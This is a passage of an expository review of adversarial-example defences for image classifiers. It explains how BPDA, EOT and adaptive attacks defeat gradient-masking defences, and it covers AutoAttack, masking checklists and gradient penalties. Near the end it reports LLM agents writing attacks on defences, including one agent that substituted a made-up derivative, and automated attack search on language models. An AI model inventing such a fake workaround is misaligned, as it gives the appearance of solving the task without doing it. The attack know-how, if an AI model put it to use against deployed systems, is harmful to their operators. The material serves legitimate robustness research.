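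Athalye and colleagues answered rounding with an attack they named Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defended network forwards exactly as the defender would. On the backward pass, the attacker replaces the blocked step with a smooth function that behaves similarly and uses that function's derivative. If the step is a preprocessor g whose output looks much like its input, the simplest stand-in is the identity function, whose derivative is 1:

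∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x)

Suppose the three-pixel classifier first rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth. Rounding doesn't change the example image (0.6, 0.5, 0.3), so its label is still A. A tiny change to any pixel has no effect on the output, so the input gradient is zero and FGSM returns the original image. If the identity function replaces rounding when the gradient is computed, the gradient is again (−1.28, 0.85, −0.43). FGSM at ε = 0.1 then produces (0.5, 0.6, 0.2), which rounding also leaves unchanged, and the classifier returns B.

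The gradient is only approximate, so the attack usually needs more steps. But the forward pass has to stay exact. When the researchers used the smooth function in both the forward and backward passes, the attack either failed or became many times less effective. For thermometer encoding, they replaced each threshold with a ramp that starts to rise at the same point.

Liu and colleagues ran BPDA for 100 steps against several ImageNet preprocessors in front of a larger network, Inception v3:

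| Preprocessing | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 0% |
| Bit-depth reduction | 77% | 0% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 74% | 0% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 68% | 34% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 61% | 45% |

The attacked images all came from those the undefended network had classified correctly, so the 45% in the last row corresponds to roughly 35% of all images. This protection lowers clean accuracy by 17 points. Part of the protection may be real, since very coarse rounding erases small changes. But the identity function approximates coarse rounding less well than fine rounding, so the attack itself is also weaker at low quality. An attacker who imitated the rounding of each wave pattern more closely might do better.

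Liu and colleagues also redesigned JPEG to preserve the patterns that carry the most information for a network. They report that the strongest setting of their method has 74% clean accuracy and 60% accuracy under BPDA. The same doubt about the stand-in applies here, and only the designers have reported these figures.

### Random choices and averaging over them

Stochastic activation pruning randomly sets some of the values inside each layer to zero, with probabilities that depend on their size, and scales up the rest to compensate. Each classification therefore uses only part of what the network has computed about the image. Clean accuracy falls slightly, and falls further as the network drops more values.

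Suppose the three-pixel classifier drops one of its weighted pixels at random on each use and multiplies the other two by 1.5. The average logit of the example image is still 0.3, but the three possible draws give −1.85, 2.35 and 0.4, so the classifier now mislabels the unmodified image one time in three. An attacker who computes the gradient from one draw gets a zero for the dropped pixel and leaves that pixel unchanged.

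The attacker can avoid this by averaging. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) uses the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

Here t is the random operation and t₁ to tₙ are n separate draws of it. In the example, the average soon has the correct sign for all three pixels, and FGSM at ε = 0.1 gives (0.5, 0.6, 0.2). The random classifier mislabels that image two times out of three.

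Evaluating a randomised defence requires a rule for what counts as a successful attack. Activation pruning had been tested only with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random draws at every step, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to 9% at ε = 0.015 and 0% at ε = 0.031. They also tried a rule that favoured the defender, counting an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten. Accuracy at ε = 0.031 was still below 10%.

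Random resizing enlarges a photograph 299 pixels square to a random size of up to 330 pixels and pads it at a random position to 331. This removes hardly any detail, so any loss of accuracy would come from showing the network objects at unfamiliar sizes and positions. There are 12,528 combinations of size and position. The designers' own strongest attack left 32.8% of the initially correct ImageNet images correct, and they considered an attack over a larger set of combinations computationally impossible. Expectation over transformation (EOT) needs only a sample of the combinations at each step, and it reduced that figure to 0%.

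### Purification loops

Purification replaces the input with a cleaner version before classification. PixelDefend adjusts the pixels within a small range to make the image more probable according to a generative model. Defense-GAN uses a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into an image. It searches for the list whose image is closest to the input and classifies that image instead. Diffusion purification adds noise to the input, then removes it in many small steps with a network trained to do so.

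These defences use a generative model to make the image more typical. This may remove an adversarial perturbation, but it may also remove an odd pen stroke or a detail that distinguishes a cat from a dog. Clean accuracy depends on how faithfully the model reproduces ordinary images, which is much easier for digits than for varied photographs. Nobody had shown Defense-GAN to be effective on CIFAR-10.

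To differentiate such a loop, the attacker has to treat it as one extremely deep network, where the chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the steps and the product tends to shrink towards zero or become extremely large. PixelDefend's designers dismissed attacks on the whole system for this reason and because they needed too much computation. BPDA skips the loop on the backward pass, as if the purified image were the input, and this was enough to reduce PixelDefend's accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%. Combining PixelDefend with adversarial training gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone.

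Defense-GAN resisted attack better because it purifies images imperfectly. Athalye and colleagues searched the generator's outputs for images that looked like the original digit but received another label. They found one for every digit they tried, with an average change of about 2.1 in the Euclidean norm, compared with 1.45 for the undefended network. A perfect Defense-GAN would return these images unchanged and so have no robustness to this attack. The real one searches imperfectly and shifts the image slightly, which was enough to make the attack fail. Using BPDA, Athalye and colleagues still reduced its accuracy to 55%.

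Researchers later repeated the mistake with diffusion models. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews 2025 work in which Kassis and colleagues traced much of the reported robustness of diffusion purification to two faults in the tests. The attacks had used incorrect gradients through the diffusion steps, and evaluators had judged each image on a single random purification. When they corrected both faults, the robustness collapsed, even for versions that take a majority vote over several purifications. A second group confirmed the finding with its own tool, DiffHammer.

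The number of random draws used in a test matters if the attacker can resubmit an image. An image that is classified correctly after 90% of purifications will usually pass a test with one draw, but an attacker who submits it 50 times has a 99.5% chance of getting at least one error.

### What remained of the 2018 defences

The table gives the CIFAR-10 and MNIST results from the case study. The limits are in the maximum norm, except for Defense-GAN. Mądry and colleagues reported the adversarial training figures in every column but the last.

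| Defence | Dataset and limit | Clean accuracy without / with the defence | Claimed robust accuracy | Recomputed robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 95% / – | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 95% / – | 80% | 30% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 95% / – | – | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 95% / slightly lower | – | 0% |
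| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 95% / – | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, Euclidean norm of about 4 | 99.3% / – | over 95% | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 95.2% / 87.3% | 45.8% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.015 | 95% / – | 16% | 15% |

The dashes in the clean-accuracy column mark missing figures. Athalye and colleagues were testing claims of robustness, and their summary of results lists only accuracy under attack, so it can't show how much most of these defences reduced clean accuracy in return for protection that turned out not to exist.

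Local intrinsic dimensionality is a detector that measures how an image's distances to its neighbours grow inside the network. Its designers did not propose it as a defence, though they argued that it was hard to evade. Adversarial examples made without regard to the detector, but with high confidence in the wrong label, passed as ordinary images 97% of the time, compared with 98% for genuine test images. The figure of over 95% for Defense-GAN comes from its designers' attack on their strongest model. That attack set no limit on the perturbation, so its high failure rate shows that the attack was not working.

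Only two defences in the study did not rely on obfuscated gradients. Both were forms of adversarial training, and they kept essentially the accuracy their designers had claimed.

The accuracy of thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training fell from 80% to 30% under BPDA. The same training without the encoding gives 47%, so the encoding made the network less robust. The training images came from a weak attack that the designers had built for encoded inputs, and the network learned to resist that attack but not BPDA. Adversarial examples copied from another network had already lowered accuracy to 67% in the designers' own results, which was a warning sign.

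### k-winners-take-all

Some later defences were explicitly designed to mask gradients. In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) proposed a network whose adversarial examples would be "evasive rather than eliminated". They replaced the usual activation function with one that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which values are kept, making the output jump. These jumps are so dense that the gradient at one point is almost useless for predicting the loss nearby. Training still works because the output changes much more smoothly with the weights than with the pixels.

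The function discards most of what each layer has computed, 90% of it if k is a tenth of the layer. On CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues report these results at ε = 0.031, with robust accuracy taken from the most successful of their attacks:

| Training | Activation | Clean accuracy | Claimed robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Standard (ReLU) | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | Largest 10% | 89.3% | 13.1% |
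| Adversarial | Standard (ReLU) | 83.5% | 43.6% |
| Adversarial | Largest 10% | 78.9% | 50.7% |

*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that the designers presented the change as barely reducing clean accuracy. Their own table shows a drop of 3.6 points with ordinary training and 4.6 points when the change is added to adversarial training. Keeping 20% of the values roughly halves the loss but also removes much of the claimed gain. Below about 10%, clean and robust accuracy both fall sharply.

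The designers of k-winners-take-all expected BPDA to fail against it, because the attack would need a smooth stand-in at every layer and the errors would accumulate. They also pointed out that white-box attacks did more damage than black-box ones, which is the opposite of what masking often produces. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* nevertheless reports attacks that circumvented it and twelve other published defences. For losses that are hard to differentiate, the paper generally recommends changing the optimisation method, for example to a black-box attack that compares the model's scores at many nearby points, since a jagged loss still has a slope when averaged over enough points. The paper also lists k-winners-take-all among the defences whose adversarial training had used too weak an attack, which was also why thermometer encoding had failed.

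### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

The 2024 defence "Ensemble everything everywhere" combines many of these ideas. It makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds noise and random colour changes, and passes them all to one network. Classifiers attached to several of the network's layers then vote. The voting rule, CrossMax, rescales the scores and takes the third-highest for each class, so no single layer can decide the result. The low-resolution copies and the noise hide fine detail, although the full-size copy keeps some of it.

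The defence was supported by more evidence than most. Its designers tested it with AutoAttack and claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. When they ran an unlimited attack towards the class "cat", cat-like features appeared in the image. Researchers had previously seen such recognisable gradients in networks that really were robust.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the model with the published code and attacked it on 100 CIFAR-10 test images, with perturbations of up to 8/255. Each of the last three attacks builds on the one in the row above.

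| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, computed on a copy that averages the votes | 32.6% |
| With EOT | 27.5% |
| With more steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3% |

After plain PGD, the biggest improvement to the attack came from removing CrossMax while computing the perturbation and restoring it for the test, a cruder version of BPDA's idea. Taking the better of this attack and a second one for each image reduced accuracy to 10.9%. The attack success rate on correctly classified images rose from about 30% under AutoAttack to about 88%. With 100 images, the sampling error on the final figure is around 3 points, far too small to change the conclusion.

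Clean accuracy is about 6 points below the 95% typical of undefended CIFAR-10 networks, though Zhang and colleagues did not train a matching undefended model. The recognisable gradients were genuine, but they were not evidence of much robustness.

An earlier version of this evaluation allowed perturbations up to ten times the limit, because each stage of the attack measured its changes from the previous stage's output. Stanislav Fort, a designer of the defence, found the bug. The corrected attack saves its images to disk, and a separate program checks them against the original images.

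### Misleading an attacker who can only query

Gradient confusion addresses a narrower threat. A company that offers a classifier online may return class probabilities but keep the weights secret. An attacker can still estimate the gradient by changing the image slightly and observing how the probabilities change. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) alter the returned probabilities so that the estimated gradient points away from the true one. Their method never changes which class has the highest probability, so clean accuracy stays the same.

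On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with perturbations limited to 0.05 in maximum norm and at most 1,000 queries per image, the defence reduced the success rate of the Square attack (a random search that changes square patches) from 99.38% to 30.71%. It reduced the success rate of a second attack, which estimates only the signs of the gradient, from 98.97% to 14.53%. The defence makes each classification take about 15% longer. It also distorts the model's probabilities. On ImageNet, the absolute changes added up to 0.58 per image on average, about twice as much as with most of the alternatives tested. Clean accuracy doesn't measure this distortion, which would affect users who rely on the model's confidence.

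The defence gives every input the same label as the original classifier, so every adversarial example for that classifier still works. The defence can only make these examples harder to find. An attacker who uses only the labels would see no difference, but Javeri and colleagues did not test such attacks. They note that attacks which use probabilities generally need fewer queries, so forcing an attacker to rely on labels could still have practical value.

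The two adaptive tests of gradient confusion, run only on ImageNet, are less demanding than they sound. The first repeats each query ten times and averages the outputs, but gradient confusion is deterministic, so all ten outputs are identical and the nine extra queries add no information. The second reverses direction when progress stalls, and it succeeded on 30.12% of the images. Neither tries to reconstruct the original probabilities from the altered ones.

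### MeanSparse, the hard case

MeanSparse also blocks derivatives while the model runs, yet an adversarially trained network with MeanSparse added is the most robust under AutoAttack of the 98 CIFAR-10 models compared in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). These are the models that RobustBench, the main robustness ranking, lists at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, start from a finished network and leave its weights alone. They pass the training images through it once and record the mean and standard deviation of every channel just before each activation function. From then on, any value within α standard deviations of its channel's mean is set to the mean:

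a′ = μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, and a′ = a otherwise

With a mean of 0.2, a standard deviation of 1 and α = 0.25, every value from −0.05 to 0.45 becomes 0.2, which removes small departures from the mean. The designers argue that these departures carry little information about the class but that an attacker can exploit them. The derivative is zero within this range, and they acknowledge that this masks the gradient.

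Adding MeanSparse to the leading network raised its robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28% and lowered its clean accuracy from 93.68% to 93.63%, a net loss of 5 of the 10,000 test images. Bunzel puts the finished model's clean accuracy 5.90 points below that of the best undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, but nearly all of that gap existed before MeanSparse was added.

α sets the strength of MeanSparse, much as the quality setting does for JPEG compression. On another large CIFAR-10 network, α = 0.25 raised accuracy under a PGD variant from 73.87% to 74.74% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.03 points. At α = 0.5, accuracy under attack was 1.5 points lower than without MeanSparse, and clean accuracy was 0.9 points lower.

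Some evidence suggests that the gain comes from more than masking. When Amini and colleagues added MeanSparse to a network without adversarial training, the gradient attack still reduced its accuracy to 0.01% or less at 8/255. Thermometer encoding on an ordinary network had appeared to give 50% robustness, so MeanSparse leaves the attacker a much more usable gradient than thermometer encoding does. That makes sense if the channel values follow a bell curve, because a band with α = 0.2 would then contain only about 16% of them.

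They also ran the Square attack, which uses no gradient, on a smaller adversarially trained network. With α = 0.2, accuracy rose from 57.37% to 60.30%, a larger gain than under the gradient attack. This evidence is helpful but not decisive, because the Square attack was about 10 points weaker than the gradient attack on this network and also relies on small changes in the scores, which the flat bands may hide.

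Their adaptive attack adds a penalty for moving any value that MeanSparse would reset, so that the perturbation works through the rest of the network. They tried it only on the smaller network, with 50 steps at 8/255:

| α | Clean accuracy | Ordinary PGD | Strongest adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No MeanSparse | 84.59% | 51.56% | 51.56% |
| 0.20 | 84.32% | 53.89% | 53.56% |
| 0.35 | 83.51% | 55.50% | 55.26% |

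Most of the gain remained under this attack, but the attack leaves the blocked derivatives at zero. The obvious alternative is BPDA with the identity function, which should approximate MeanSparse well because MeanSparse changes each value only slightly. Another is to compute the perturbation on the same network with MeanSparse removed, as Zhang and colleagues did with CrossMax. Amini and colleagues describe neither test, and nobody else appears to have published an adaptive evaluation of the leading model.

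Only the 1.57 points that MeanSparse appears to add are in doubt. Even if the entire gain came from masking, the model should keep roughly the 73.71% of the adversarially trained network it is built on.

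## Testing whether a defence is robust or only hides its gradients

Clean accuracy depends only on the network and the test images, but robust accuracy also depends on how good the attack was. A weak attack makes the gain in robustness look larger than it is and doesn't change the measured loss of clean accuracy, so it always makes the trade-off look better than it is.

Feature scattering, a 2019 variant of adversarial training, proved less robust than first reported. Its CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of 89.98%, and its designers reported a robust accuracy of 60.6% at 8/255. Both figures are higher than those for the network that Mądry and colleagues released, which has a clean accuracy of 87.14% and a reported robust accuracy of 47.04%. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on both networks, they measured a robust accuracy of 36.64% for feature scattering and 44.04% for the older network.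 Feature scattering was therefore 2.8 points more accurate on clean images but 7.4 points less robust.

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 networks without random components. For 48 of them, they measured a lower accuracy under attack than the designers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest masked gradients. Each conflicts with something that should hold when an attack works properly.

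One sign that a defence only hides its gradients is that a one-step attack such as FGSM beats an iterative one such as PGD. PGD can take the same step as FGSM and then improve on it, so it should do at least as well. If it does worse, it has probably become stuck at a local maximum of the loss, although the loss is higher elsewhere within the perturbation limit.

Another sign of hidden gradients is that a black-box attack beats a white-box attack. A white-box attacker should do at least as well, because they know everything the black-box attacker knows and can ignore the gradient. On a k-winners-take-all network, Croce and Hein's best gradient attack left 32.34% of images correctly classified, while the Square attack, which uses no gradient, left 20.44%. In earlier tests by the defence's designers, white-box attacks had done more damage than black-box ones, so the absence of this sign may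 only mean that the black-box attack was weak too. A small black-box advantage doesn't prove that a defence hides its gradients, either. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, the Square attack left 88.56% correctly classified and the best gradient attack left 90.57%.

An attack with no perturbation limit should succeed on every image, since the attacker could replace the image with one from another class. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) ran unlimited PGD on CIFAR-10 networks, and a network trained with adversarial interpolation still classified 4% of the images correctly. But accuracy fell to 0% on the five other networks that Gomes judged to be masking their gradients, so this test detects only some cases of gradient masking.

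Random search should also not succeed where gradient attacks fail. The linear model from Goodfellow and colleagues helps explain why. If n weights all have size m, a perturbation that follows the gradient moves the logit by εmn, whereas random signs mostly cancel and typically move it by about εm√n. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the random perturbation typically has about 1/28 of the effect. Even the best of 100,000 random draws would usually move the logit only about 16% as far as the gradient perturbation does. If random draws find adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed, the gradient must have pointed in the wrong direction.

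Finally, a larger perturbation limit should help the attacker. Every perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so the attacker's success rate cannot fall and should normally rise a lot. In Gomes's tests, doubling the limit lowered accuracy under PGD from 29.5% to 8.0% on an adversarially trained network, but only from 73.5% to 70.0% on one defended by adversarial interpolation.

Any of these signs is good evidence that a better attack exists. Their absence doesn't show that a defence is robust, and Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might miss some kinds of masking. Researchers nevertheless began to treat the list as a sufficient test. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that did so.

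### A defence with none of the signs

Their counterexample is parametric noise injection, which adds random noise to a network's weights or layer outputs at every use. The network learns the strength of the noise during adversarial training. Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked them at 4/255. One version of the defence gave these results:

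| Network | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Under PGD with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 78.12% | 50.94% | – |
| With noise | 82.54% | 60.38% | 42.62% |

Adding noise to the network seems to improve clean accuracy by 4.4 points and robust accuracy under ordinary PGD by 9.4 points. But when the attacker averages each gradient over 25 random draws (the EOT method), the noisy network is 8.3 points less robust than the plain one. The same reversal occurred in all 16 noisy networks tested, including transformers that classified all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

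The checklist probably missed this because the noise weakens the gradient without making it useless. For instance, PGD still did more damage than FGSM, which left 72.68% of images correct. Popovic and colleagues relied on the designers' paper for the claim that the defence shows none of the five signs, and do not report rerunning those checks on their own networks. They recommend adding EOT to the checklist, but say the expanded checklist may still not catch everything.

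### Measuring masking by degree

Gomes objected that the signs mostly give a yes or no answer, and tried five measures that give a number instead. One of the two that worked best is the cosine similarity between the perturbations that FGSM and PGD find for the same image, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The other, PGD collinearity, compares the perturbation after each PGD step with the perturbation after the next, so it is low when the attack keeps changing direction. Both measures fell as the gap between accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under stronger attacks grew.

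The table gives some of Gomes's CIFAR-10 results at 8/255. The percentages appear to come from about 200 images.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | FGSM–PGD similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93.0% | 28.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.07 |
| Trained on PGD images | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 27.5% | 0.72 |
| Trained on FGSM images, first run | 67.0% | 33.5% | 27.5% | 26.0% | 0.70 |
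| Trained on FGSM images, second run | 78.0% | 73.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.07 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 91.5% | 76.0% | 73.5% | 39.0% | 0.45 |
| Feature scattering | 87.0% | 71.5% | 67.5% | 39.0% | 0.48 |

The undefended network scores as low as the worst masked one, although PGD easily fools it. A low similarity therefore shows that the loss is strongly curved around the image. It suggests masking only if the network also seems to resist some attack. Gomes adds that scores depend on the architecture, so an evaluator first needs a reference score from a robust network of the same type.

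Durgule's results give another reason for caution about judging robustness by gradient alignment. He recorded every PGD step at ε = 0.1 on 3,000 correctly classified Fashion-MNIST images for each network. The networks adversarially trained at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2 have similar robust accuracies at that limit, 72.98% and 75.26%, but the average cosine similarity between successive gradients at the start of the attack was 0.758 for the first and 0.198 for the second. Ranking the two by gradient alignment would put the slightly more robust network far behind.

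Durgule also found that the average loss curves of these two networks looked alike, and contrasts this with the 60-point gap between their robust accuracies at ε = 0.2. But he recorded the curves at ε = 0.1, where the accuracies are also close, which weakens the contrast. The number of steps before the label changed separated the networks more clearly, but a network that hides its gradients would also take many steps to fool, so this measure can't distinguish masking from robustness. Durgule attacked the networks only with PGD, so the low alignment of the ε = 0.2 network could itself result from masking.

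### AutoAttack and the logit-ratio loss

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to give a reliable result without any tuning by the evaluator. It combines four attacks:

1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. This version of PGD starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far.
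2. Auto-PGD with a loss based on a ratio of logits, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
3. FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
4. The Square attack, which uses only the model's scores, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

The second attack addresses the saturated softmax. Its difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, in the untargeted form, is

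DLR = −(z_y − the largest wrong logit) / (the largest logit − the third-largest logit)

For logits of 4, 2 and 0, with the first class correct, the loss is −(4 − 2)/(4 − 0) = −0.5. A network distilled at T = 20 might have logits of 80, 40 and 0, which also give a loss of −0.5. Multiplying every logit by a constant scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the loss and its gradient stay the same. The denominator uses the third-largest logit because, with the second-largest, the loss would be −1 for every correctly classified image and its gradient would be zero.

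Croce and Hein had to divide the logits by a constant before PGD with the cross-entropy loss became effective against neural level sets, a CIFAR-10 defence. The DLR loss makes it unnecessary to search for a suitable constant, as the first row of this table shows. The perturbation limit is 0.031 or 8/255, and the last network in the table is by Mądry and colleagues.

| CIFAR-10 defence | Clean | Cross-entropy | DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Designers' figure |
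|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Replacement for the softmax loss | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| Adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |

The three gradient attacks give results within half a point of each other on the adversarially trained network, but differ by up to 89 points on the masked networks, where no single attack is always best. FAB didn't change any labels on the k-winners-take-all network. Across all 49 networks, the DLR attack was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four, while each of the others was at least 59 points behind on some network.

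### What AutoAttack misses

The standard version of AutoAttack computes one gradient per step, which isn't enough against a randomised defence. For such defences, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at every step and let the Square attack accept a change only if it helped on average over 20 runs. They also left out FAB, because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a little noise restores the correct label. In all nine tests of randomised defences, the modified version found lower accuracy than the designers had reported, by more than 10 points in seven cases.

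Faulty gradients are harder to deal with because three of AutoAttack's four attacks depend on backpropagation. If the defence's code returns wrong derivatives, as in early tests of diffusion purification, only the Square attack is unaffected, and its 5,000 queries may be too few. On the k-winners-take-all network, Croce and Hein doubled the number of queries and restarted the Square attack ten times, which lowered accuracy from 20.44% to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. An adaptive attack by other researchers reduced it to 0%. For the defence in "Ensemble everything everywhere", accuracy was about 50 points higher under AutoAttack than under an attack fitted to the defence.

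Even a correct gradient can steer an attack in a poor direction if one part of the loss outweighs another. The DLR loss, for example, rises both when the correct logit falls and when a wrong one grows. Following the steeper of the two may not lead to the nearest error. Talluri reports that Guo and colleagues designed an attack to address this problem, and that it outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

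### Masking that nobody intended

The two networks trained on FGSM images in Gomes's table used the same recipe. The second learned to resist FGSM, a one-step attack, without becoming robust, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. Its clean accuracy is higher than the first network's (78.0% against 67.0%) and its accuracy under FGSM is more than twice as high, so an evaluator who used only FGSM would choose it, but PGD fools it on every image.

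TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training with an adjustable balance between clean and robust accuracy, can also mask gradients. Talluri reports a 2025 finding by Li and colleagues that this masking depends on the batch size, the learning rate and the parameter that sets the balance. This doesn't discredit TRADES in general, since the CIFAR-10 network its designers published lost only 3.4 points of robust accuracy when Croce and Hein retested it, from 56.43% to 53.08%. But a team that trains its own TRADES network with other settings can't assume that its PGD results are sound.

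Even training with an unrelated aim can mask gradients. Differentially private training limits how much a network can reveal about any one training image by capping the length of each image's weight gradient at every step and adding random noise. Earlier work found that some settings also seemed to make an MNIST network resist PGD. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) repeated the test in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* and saw the same effect. With a high cap and strong noise, PGD's success rate at ε = 0.3 stopped rising after about ten steps and never reached 100%.

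They then ran the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted labels. Within a Euclidean distance of 1, it fooled one of these apparently resistant private networks on 98.3% of the images, compared with 19.1% for the same architecture without privacy. Many of the private network's internal gradients were zero and the rest were very large. A second architecture with the same privacy settings showed no plateau under PGD, so the masking came from a combination of privacy settings and network design that would be hard to predict.

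### Automating the search for an attack

If no fixed set of attacks is enough, experts have to spend time designing a new attack for each unusual defence. In 2021, Yao, Bielik and colleagues automated part of this work by breaking adaptive attacks into reusable components and searching over combinations of them. Their search outperformed AutoAttack in an evaluation of 24 defences.

Talluri's AUTO-ART, from 2026, is a testing framework that screens a model before running computationally intensive attacks. One screening score measures how well a network separates the classes internally. The score's ranking of ten CIFAR-10 models was nearly the same as AutoAttack's, and it took about 12 seconds of computing per model instead of 360. The score could help testers decide which models to test first.

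The framework's main test for masking is less convincing. It flags a model when the average length of the input gradient exceeds 0.1. That could catch the overfitted FGSM network, whose gradients are large, but a distilled network whose gradients round to zero would pass. The test flagged two of the ten models, and one of them, a network from 2020, had shown no sign of masking in Gomes's tests. Talluri reports that the test detects 92% of masked configurations, but he chose the threshold to reach that rate on 12 known cases, so the figure doesn't show how well the test would work on new ones.

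Language models can also write attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well they do this against 75 implementations of image defences. Research code from 46 papers supplies 51 of these, and the other 24 are tidy versions from a self-study course. The agent receives the defence's code, a perturbation limit and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the limit. The attack succeeds if it reduces the defence's accuracy to less than half its clean accuracy.

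The agent has to get the defence running, make it differentiable, run FGSM to check that the gradient is useful, and extend the attack to PGD. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did best on research code among the first models, completed these steps for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 defences respectively, a final success rate of about 21%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the research code. Old software was one obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow. Masked gradients were another, and the agent never found the right repair when a gradient existed but did not help the attack. In one case it replaced a blocked step with a made-up derivative that returned the sum of the pixels.

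In their July 2025 conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defences and an ensemble of agents broke 37%. Even a perfect attacker might not break every defence, because a robust one can keep more than half of its clean accuracy under attack, as adversarial training on CIFAR-10 often does.

Nobody appears to have published results on this benchmark for agents released in 2026, and the newest model on the project's public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Current agents would probably do much better. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents searching for attacks on language models found some that beat more than 30 existing methods, and argues that any new defence should have to withstand this kind of search.

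## Penalising the input gradient during training

A designer can also penalise the input gradient directly by adding its size to the training objective. Training then favours weights that label the training images correctly and keep the loss flat around them. The finished network contains no rounding, random choices or deliberately inflated logits, so an attacker can differentiate it as usual. Tests with AutoAttack show that a strong enough penalty makes the network's decisions more robust to attack. It also lowers clean accuracy, by an amount that depends largely on the penalty's weight.

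### The objective and its link to FGSM

Training with a gradient penalty minimises

L(x) + λ · ‖∇ₓL(x)‖

averaged over the training images. The bars stand for a norm, and the constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0 this is ordinary training. Harris Drucker and Yann Le Cun introduced the method in 1992 as "double backpropagation", to help networks do better on new data. Ross and Doshi-Velez note that Papernot and colleagues mentioned it as a possible defence when they proposed distillation, but knew of nobody who had tested it.

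The penalty has a direct connection to attacks. When an image changes by a small amount v, the loss changes by about v · ∇ₓL, which is each pixel's change times its derivative, added up over all pixels. Within a limit of ε per pixel, FGSM makes this sum as large as possible. Each pixel then adds ε times the absolute value of its derivative, so

largest rise in loss ≈ ε · ‖∇ₓL‖₁

where the L1 norm, ‖·‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values. For the three-pixel classifier, the derivatives of −1.28, 0.85 and −0.43 have an L1 norm of about 2.55. At ε = 0.1 the formula predicts a rise of 0.255, and the actual rise under FGSM is 0.30.

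The loss on the FGSM image is therefore roughly L + ε‖∇ₓL‖₁, which is the penalised training objective with λ = ε. Penalising the L1 norm thus approximates one-step adversarial training, but the network is trained only on ordinary images.

If the attacker's limit is on the Euclidean norm, the same argument leads to a penalty on the Euclidean norm of the gradient. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, square the norm in both cases. They derive the square by replacing the attacker's hard limit with a penalty on the attacker that grows with the square of the perturbation's norm. Squaring also concentrates the gradient penalty on the images with the largest gradients.

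### Where the approximation fails

The formula treats the loss as a straight line. Finlay and Oberman add a term for the error:

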